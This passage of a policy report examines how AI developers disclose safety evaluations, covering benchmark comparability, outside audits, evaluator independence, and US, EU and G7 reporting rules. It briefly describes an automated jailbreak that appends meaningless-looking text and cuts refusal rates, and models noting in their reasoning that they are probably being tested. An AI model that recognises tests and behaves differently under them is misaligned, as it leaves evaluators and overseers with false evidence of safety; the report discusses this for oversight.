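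Readers cannot tell whether a high score on a saturated benchmark with public prompts means that models have become safer, that developers have trained them on similar prompts, or both. But public prompts let anyone repeat the test and look for mistakes in the grading, which is impossible with AILuminate's official test.

The choice of attack can also change the ranking. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on HarmBench with and without an automated jailbreak that adds meaningless-looking text to each request. Scores fell by 25.9% on average with the jailbreak. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the ordinary requests (0.90 to 0.85) but lower under attack (0.60 to 0.77). Even on the same test, a customer worried about careless users and one worried about attackers should have chosen different models.

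### NIST's tests with withheld data

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models (NIST, 2026). NIST scores every model on the same data with the same metrics, so the developers do not choose the settings.

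NIST will publish each model's name, task, metric and score, with the score's uncertainty. This is much more useful than MLCommons' anonymous jailbreak results.

AITE does not yet measure safety, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes it as focused on "AI model safety analysis". NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, in which models interpret images of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), check variants in the human genome, and recognise emergencies in pictures. The emergency test measures how well a model does a task, not whether it would help with an attack or disobey its operator, though failing to spot a fire could be dangerous.

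The programme is also very small. It started with results from a single example model, and NIST plans to accept only a few more tests and models in the first of four phases. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that readers should not expect similar results on new data. The published plans don't rule out safety tests, so someone with a suitable private dataset, such as unpublished fraud requests, could propose one.

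### Tests by government institutes

Having several testers run the same test on one model can show how much the results depend on the tester. If they use the same questions and settings, any difference in results that chance can't explain must come from details they failed to align. The international network of AI institutes began with a pilot in November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, hallucination and multilingual ability. The network's later guidance on automated tests covers many of the settings that testers would have to agree on.

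The audit for Evaluation Cards found that testers who don't coordinate often disagree. A joint exercise is useful if it shows how much of that disagreement disappears when testers share their settings. To show this, the institutes need to publish each tester's score as well as the joint conclusion.

Governments also test models without publishing the results. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, as NIST's testing centre was then called, examine their models before release. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said that by June administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a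 new executive order. The centre continued to test models internally.

Secret tests can improve safety, because the developer may fix a weakness and officials may prepare for an attack, but they don't help customers or the public compare models. The rules for the tests are not fully public either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

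### What an audit card records

When only the developer can run a test, readers have to take the developer's word for the result unless an outsider checks it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a safety claim, add an independent method and bring in expertise that the developer lacks. An assessment's value depends on what the outsider was allowed to do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited model access, limited information and little time.

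An audit card describes these conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) developed the format from 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. The format has six features, and evaluators must also state their assumptions, justify their choices and explain the limitations. The card can be a separate document or a section in a model report.

Cedar, the invented outside tester, found that Alder's model refused 91% of harmful requests, compared with the 98% that Alder reported. An audit card for Cedar's test might contain the following:

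| Feature | What the card records | Cedar's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | Four testers who specialise in fraud; no weapons expert |
| What | The scope and purpose, and when the result will be out of date | The model without Alder's filters; out of date after further training |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the score | Alder's 1,000 requests, one attempt each, graded by a language model |
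| Access and resources | Access to the model, time, computation and funding | Filters off; no access to the model's reasoning; five working days |
| Integrity | Who selected and paid the evaluators | Alder did both |
| Review | Independent review and a way to correct mistakes | No outside review; a contact address for corrections |

Readers of the card know that Cedar turned off the filters, which may explain the lower score. They also know that nobody with the right expertise checked the answers about weapons, and that Cedar might hope for more work from Alder. The card helps readers decide which parts of Cedar's result to rely on, but it doesn't prove that the result is right.

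Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly they covered each feature, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Thirteen reports gave no information about access, and none covered it comprehensively.

Outside evaluators scored no better than developers on integrity. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute scored zero, and the only three reports that scored above zero came from Google and Cohere. The scores measure what a report discloses, not how its evaluators behaved, so they don't show that the outside evaluators were less honest. But readers of those seven reports could not check for conflicts of interest, and concern about such conflicts is one of the main reasons for wanting an outside evaluator.

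Some evaluators have since become more open. METR's page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each evaluation as either a partnership with the developer or work done without company involvement. The tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, were partnerships. According to NPR, several evaluators have also adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that includes questions about access and conflicts of interest.

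According to SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the model before release, although the standard warns that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four days. Without the disclosure, readers of its findings might have taken the absence of a serious problem as much stronger evidence of safety than it was.

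### Levels of assurance

Audit cards give readers many facts to weigh for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that summarise how much confidence an audit can support. The levels don't measure safety, since an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards were inadequate.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At AAL-2, which is the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.

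AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. No current audit can do this, so readers of an outside assessment are still trusting the developer to some extent.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's security, internal use of models and safety decisions, and to interview staff, because testing the released model alone would miss some risks that arise inside the company. For example, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months before publishing a model report, or thieves could steal the model's weights.

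Audit results would also expire. If Cedar tested Alder's model in March and Alder retrained it in April, the March result should no longer count as current. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic reviews of the company, new checks after major changes, and continuous automated monitoring.

The paper proposes several ways to protect auditors' independence, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contracts that stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from greater demand for audits. But the paper also suggests supervising auditors through accreditation and an official body that could withdraw it.

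### The commitments of September 2026

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked independent audits. Two developments in September partly addressed this.

In the middle of the month, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR calls this the field's first embedded partnership with an outside evaluator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed interest in a similar arrangement.

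At the end of the month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document. They made voluntary promises to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

An embedded evaluator might avoid some of the problems that SecureBio had. Someone already inside the company doesn't have to fit all the work into the last few days before a release, and can see how staff reach a decision as well as the result. This could bring an audit closer to AAL-2. However, a company can promise to work with an evaluator without specifying what the evaluator may see, how long the work will last or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings. An audit card or AEF-1 disclosure for each arrangement would cover most of these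 details.

### Objections to relying on outside evaluators

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) objects to treating access as evidence. Many tests require access, but an evaluator working at the company's offices can still run a poor test, or a good one that does not support the company's claim. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test.

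Giving evaluators more access can still improve the evidence. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to detect that it has recognised a test, but Apollo Research (2026) points out that evaluators can do this only if the developer lets them. An evaluator without that access might report good behaviour and miss a passage where the model wrote that it was probably being tested.

#### Dependence on the companies

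Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and often for money or free computation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities, said evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An evaluator that complains or publishes harsh findings might not get access next time.

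Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest, because it also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this. Accenture may well keep the two jobs separate, but it would benefit commercially if customers believed Anthropic's models were safe.

METR disclosed less obvious ties to AI companies. They don't pay it, but they give it free use of their products and access to unreleased models, and it acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees.

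Complete separation between evaluators and developers may be unrealistic. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, says there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, points out that people with the necessary expertise will usually have had contact with the companies during their careers. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel suggests that universities and government agencies could do more of the work. However, they also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be, which would at least prevent companies from setting all the terms.

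#### Findings without a published response

Even an excellent evaluation does little good if the developer ignores it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

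For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response had to be a measure such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. They also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced government policy, but only one had led to binding action.

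The 86% figure is based on public evidence, so the true share of ignored findings is probably lower. A developer could fix a weakness without mentioning the evaluator, or already have known about it from its own tests. It might also keep quiet about a new safeguard to avoid helping attackers. Readers can't tell these developers from ones that did nothing. The study ends before the September commitments, so it can't show whether they have changed anything.

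Casper also contributed to *Audit Cards*, *Frontier AI Auditing* and the paper on external access, so these four works are not fully independent evidence that outside evaluation needs stronger rules. Even so, the number of missing responses is a serious problem for developers that cite outside testing as a reason to trust them. They could answer much of the criticism by listing in the model report each significant finding, what they changed in response, and whether the evaluator tested the change.

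## What laws and international agreements require developers to publish

Most disclosure standards are voluntary, and so is most outside testing. But since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish some information about their safety evaluations, and the European Union has begun to apply its own rules. The G7 countries also have a voluntary reporting scheme. These rules make it harder for developers to publish nothing, but developers can still choose most of their tests and settings.

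### California's SB 53

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models. Its successor, SB 53, is much narrower. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes it as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its reporting duties began in January 2026.

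California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish two kinds of document (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, archived in AGORA).

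One document the company has to publish is a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, and how it incorporates national and international standards. The company has to follow the framework and review it every year.

The other is a transparency report, which is due by the time the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers also have to summarise:

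- their assessments of catastrophic risk;
- the results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps they took to follow their framework.

A developer can put all of this in its model card or system card instead of writing a separate document.

"Catastrophic risk" here refers only to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

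Suppose Alder, the invented chatbot developer, is large enough for the law to apply. Alder could leave out the result that its model refused only 86% of fraud requests, because helping a human fraudster isn't on the list. It would have to summarise its assessment of help with weapons of mass destruction, but could write only that the model "refused every request in our test". SB 53 does not specifically require Alder to report the number of requests, the number of attempts or whether the safeguards were on. A report could satisfy the law while omitting most of what STREAM recommends.

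The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If Alder knew that the model complied on a second attempt, it would take a legal risk by claiming that the model could not help with weapons. It is less clear whether Alder would break the rule by accurately reporting only the first attempt.

Developers can redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. This requirement covers only redactions, so a developer that never included the number of attempts in its summary doesn't have to explain the omission.

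The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including a failure to follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish the basic facts, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

Companies do not need to publish a transparency report for models they use only internally. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so officials may learn about a dangerous internal model long before the public does.

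California's legislature says in the opening findings of its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. The law's requirements are mandatory but barely standardised. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practices in their transparency reports. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measured the law against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. It calls the result "foundational but limited", which seems fair for the rules on evaluations.

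### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments brought it closer to California's law. The two laws use the same thresholds for computation and revenue, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same grounds for redaction.

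Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two states' laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The required subjects are the same, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each one. New York could use "in detail" to reject a vague framework, but the phrase doesn't apply to the transparency report, which is where developers report evaluation results.

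New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state every two years, but it covers ownership and contact details rather than safety tests.

The most important difference for comparability is that New York is setting up an office, within its Department of Financial Services, that can write further rules. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. For example, it could require every test summary to state the model version, the safeguards and the number of attempts. The law does not oblige the office to write such a rule, but if it did, developers would probably use the same report in California, so disclosure could improve in both states.

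### Illinois' SB 315

Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 into law in July 2026 as the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, because regulators will no longer rely only on documents that developers write.

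The Illinois law applies to the same large developers as the other two. From January 2028, these developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalties match New York's.

Law firms disagree about when the transparency reports are due. Wilson Sonsini lists only the framework and audit duties as starting in 2028, with most others starting in 2027. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, says transparency reporting also starts in 2028. The difference may not matter much, because large developers already have to publish similar reports in California.

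The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, describes how the audits would work, though some details may have changed in the final text. The auditor would see unredacted documents and check whether the company had substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor's report would describe any material deviations, the company's internal controls, the audit method and any conflicts of interest. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

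This audit would check whether Alder followed its own framework, not necessarily whether its model was safe. If the framework promised ten attempts at every harmful request and Alder made only one, the auditor could report that. But a single attempt would comply if the framework didn't specify a number. The audit would therefore be most useful when companies make specific promises, which gives them a reason to keep their promises vague.

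The Senate's version also prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but its definitions don't explain that term. The ban would clearly stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it would exclude a firm like Accenture, which works inside Anthropic as an evaluator and also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses.

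California has also passed two laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them, neither law orders frontier developers to commission audits. The registry could also help Illinois companies find qualified auditors.

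One clause in the Senate's version of SB 315 would require large developers to provide their summaries "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". This could make it much easier to collect results from many companies. But the clause doesn't name a schema or any fields, so one company could publish a table of scores with their settings and another a text file containing the sentence "refused every request in our test". Software could read both files but not compare the results. Referring to a common schema, such as the one from Every Eval Ever, would help, provided a field for safeguards were added to it.

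### The EU's Model Report

Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* calls the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models the closest existing legislation to SB 53. The EU's AI Act applies the strictest of these rules to models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

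The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not specify the protocols. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but those that don't still have to show that they comply with the Act.

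Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office before they put a model on the market. In the report, the company explains how it evaluated the model, what it found, which safeguards it applied and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company also includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The Code sets some general requirements for the tests. For example, testers should try hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities to match what likely misusers could achieve.

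The public receives much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office might therefore learn that Alder allowed one attempt and Birch allowed ten, while their customers see only "98% refused" and "91% refused".

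Like the tiered disclosure that ISED recommends, this arrangement protects sensitive details, and the AI Office can ask questions about unclear results. But the public benefits from the comparison only if the AI Office acts on it or publishes some of what it learns.

The AI Act's fines are also much larger than the American ones. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with a $1 million penalty in California.

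### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023, and a voluntary reporting framework followed under Italy's presidency in 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the framework. Organisations that develop advanced AI answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Participants decide how much to reveal, and organisations that don't take part face no penalty.

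The OECD used the first round of answers to compare companies' practices. According to a summary in the New Telegraph, a Nigerian newspaper, it found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools for examining how models behave. Larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society. Watermarks and other tools for identifying AI-generated content were still uncommon outside some large firms.

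These findings help show which practices have spread and which haven't. The OECD could also reach smaller companies that fall outside the state laws. But the comparison relies on self-reports, and larger companies may have looked more advanced partly because they had more staff to write the answers.

The framework also covers methods more than results. Alder and Birch could both truthfully answer that they test how often their models refuse harmful requests, and readers still would not know which model is safer.

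Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, argues that voluntary reporting can reduce regulatory fragmentation by providing "common reference points". Amanda Craig of Microsoft hopes the framework will streamline reporting and align expectations. It might do both if regulators accepted the same answers, since companies would then not have to describe their risk management differently for each government.

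### What the instruments standardise

A reasonable expectation is that laws written for a fast-changing technology will standardise the form of a report a little and the tests hardly at all. The five instruments mostly bear this out:

| Instrument | Format | Procedure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | List of subjects to summarise | None | Developer sets its own |
| RAISE Act | Same list; the new office could add to it | None | Developer sets its own |
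| SB 315 | Similar list; Senate version requires machine-readable summaries | Rules for the audit, not for the safety tests | Developer sets its own |
| EU AI Act and Code | More detailed list, mainly for the AI Office | General requirements for good testing | Developer sets its own and justifies it to the AI Office |
| Hiroshima framework | Common questions | None | None |

The EU is a partial exception on testing procedure, because its elicitation requirements rule out deliberately weak tests. But two companies could still meet those requirements with different questions, harnesses and scoring rules.

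The computing and revenue figures in the three state laws determine which companies are covered, not which test results are acceptable. A company that sets a very high danger threshold has to describe it in its framework. Readers can then criticise the threshold, but the laws set no upper limit on it.

This restraint makes sense because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, argues for this reason that mandatory transparency is the right starting point. For example, if California had written HELM Safety's tests into law in 2024, developers might now have to report scores on mostly saturated benchmarks.

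Benchmarks become outdated quickly, which is an argument against writing specific tests into law. That argument is much weaker for basic facts about a test, because readers will need to know the model version, the safeguards and the number of attempts for as long as developers publish scores. Lawmakers could require developers to publish these facts without dictating which tests they use.

### The first year of SB 53

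*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed SB 53 a little over a year after it passed. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the companies' claims. This is meant to give policymakers better evidence before serious harm occurs.

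California has made more progress on requiring disclosure than on checking what developers disclose. Singer and colleagues say the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. If the state has not settled the level of detail, readers can't expect two companies' frameworks to match.

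Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that California's Office of Emergency Services initially had no official system for reporting incidents, only contact details. The office's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. It will be anonymised and will not cover ordinary test results, so it won't help readers compare developers.

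SB 53's clearest achievement so far may be its influence on other states. Singer and colleagues credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. Some contributors to their report now have a stake in the subject: one writer has since joined Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. This doesn't invalidate their conclusions, but it is a reason to look for other assessments too.

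Two reports from the law's first year show how much room it leaves. A system card can serve as a transparency report, so OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1 can both be read this way. The table compares OpenAI's jailbreak test with Anthropic's summary of its findings on chemical and biological weapons:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company assessed | Whether the model refuses a fixed set of jailbreaks | Whether the model can replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon |
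| Form of the result | Refusal rate | Judgement in words |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval, but no number of runs | "Some uncertainty" |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | "More permissive" in one passage, none in another |
| Comparison | Earlier OpenAI models | Anthropic's own threshold |

Readers can't rank the models from these entries because OpenAI measured how well its model resists attack, while Anthropic judged how much its model could help an attacker. Both cards contain many other tests, but SB 53 would not require OpenAI to add a test of expert replacement, or Anthropic to add a refusal rate. It also doesn't specifically require OpenAI to state the number of prompts.

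SB 53 also probably does not explain the length of these cards, because both companies published detailed reports before the law existed. The law probably matters more for large developers that had disclosed little and for any company that might otherwise stop publishing when its results look bad.

The summaries could also be more informative about outside evaluation. SB 53 requires large developers to state the "extent" to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not define "extent". A developer might name the evaluators and describe their tests without saying how long they had. In Astra's case, the public learned from SecureBio that it had only four days. California could clarify that "extent" includes the time and access evaluators received, which would bring part of an audit card into a legally required report.

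Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the real test of SB 53 will be the value of the information it produces. One year is too short to judge that value fully, but the text alone shows that the law does not make evaluation results comparable.

### Giving voluntary standards legal effect

A legislature can refer to a document written by others, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, instead of writing technical rules itself. The reference can have very different effects depending on its wording.

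The weakest kind of requirement only makes a company explain how it uses standards. SB 53 and the RAISE Act take this approach. They require developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices, but neither law names a particular standard.

Even so, such a clause can make a voluntary standard binding if a company promises to follow it. Suppose Alder promises in its framework to publish its test sets, metrics and tools under Measure 2.1 of the AI RMF. California requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so Alder could face a penalty of up to $1 million if it left these details out. If Alder instead wrote that the AI RMF "informs" its approach, the attorney general would have almost nothing to enforce.

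California law allows a developer to meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead. The Office of Emergency Services must first designate the document, whose reporting rules must be at least as strict as the state's, and the developer must declare that it will comply. A developer that then fails to follow the document violates state law, so federal guidance that was only advice would become binding on any developer that chose it.

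New York has a similar provision, and in both states it covers incident reports, not evaluation results. The AI RMF could not qualify in its current form because it sets no deadline for reporting incidents. The Senate's version of Illinois' SB 315 would let a federal document replace the state's requirements more broadly, but only if that document also required independent audits. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have accepted a developer's agreement to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

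Laws can also protect companies that follow a standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, can give a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. Following the profile remains voluntary.

The main argument for such references is consistency. Reason Foundation points out that states are already defining "frontier" AI differently. A Michigan bill, for example, has no computing threshold and covers companies that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. Following the same national and international standards would spare developers from using "a dozen different playbooks", and readers could look for the same facts in every report. Specialists can also revise a technical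 standard more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

Easy revision also has a drawback, because a law that refers to the latest version of a document can change in meaning without a vote. The White House has told NIST to remove several subjects from the AI RMF, and those removals would automatically apply to any law that referred to the latest version. If the law named version 1.0 instead, lawmakers would control the content, but the reference could become outdated. A reasonable compromise is to name a version and let a regulator approve updates after public comment.

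Legal force could also change how people write the standards. Companies that help draft them have more reason to oppose a demanding requirement if they could be fined for ignoring it. This could weaken NIST's documentation templates, which are still in draft. But regulators and consumer groups would also have more reason to take part.

The most serious objection is that the AI RMF is too flexible to enforce as a disclosure rule. If a law required Alder and Birch to "follow the AI RMF", both could satisfy it with the reports they already have. Their customers might then assume the government had approved both models as safe, even though nobody had compared them.

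A narrower document would be better, such as a profile of NIST's model template that made the basic test settings compulsory. New York's new office could refer to it under its existing power to consider further publication requirements.

These state rules could all be short-lived. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the US government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The paper also describes an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks. If Congress adopts that idea, it will have to decide whether to copy the states' lists of subjects that developers must cover or to specify the facts they must publish with each evaluation result.

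## Why developers have been slow to adopt common formats

The laws let developers choose most of their tests and settings, so a common format will spread only if developers want one or someone with power over them requires it. So far, companies differ widely even in what they promise to publish.

### What developers promise and publish

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored these documents on 65 criteria for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. On the transparency of evaluation results, scores ranged from 0% to 77%:

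| Company | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 77% | Promises summaries for the public and its staff, and information for government and its board |
| OpenAI | 64% | Promises to publish what decided a major release, but not to alert others if a model reaches its highest danger level |
| Microsoft | 64% | Promises public information about a model's capabilities and limitations |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | "Aims" to tell governments about dangerous models, with no promise to publish results |

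None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

These scores measure what companies promise, which can differ from what they do. Google DeepMind made no promise to publish results, yet its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most detailed of spring 2025. Anthropic has issued a newer version of its framework than the one the researchers quote, so its 77% score may be out of date.

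*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked what 13 companies publish against 100 indicators, on subjects ranging from training data to how people use the model. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of this fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. They also made some indicators stricter, so a company no longer gets a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation". Some of the low scorers, including xAI, were new to the index. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

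According to the index, most companies published results on their models' capabilities and risks, but they often gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or had seen it before.

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models (1.1%) had such results by launch.

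SemiAnalysis counted results on subjects such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy and dangerous capabilities, and ignored general statements that a company had tested its models. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and attacks on its own models. Readers cannot match that statement to any model version.

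Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, notes that the 3.6% measures only disclosure, so the companies may have tested their models privately. SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's results towards its other sizes, so a developer that tested one model and released it in ten sizes would get a rate of 10%. It warned against ranking companies by their rates because companies name and count their versions differently.

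SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American developers, so its count doesn't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. Its most worrying finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. The number of model sizes doesn't explain that gap, because a developer could close it by reporting on one flagship model.

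Some of the promises have also weakened. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute urged companies to reverse their "backsliding" on commitments to pause development. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the institute gave no company more than a C+ and accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". These grades cover much more than disclosure, but a company loosening its other safety commitments seems unlikely to adopt a strict reporting format voluntarily.

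### Cost and release deadlines

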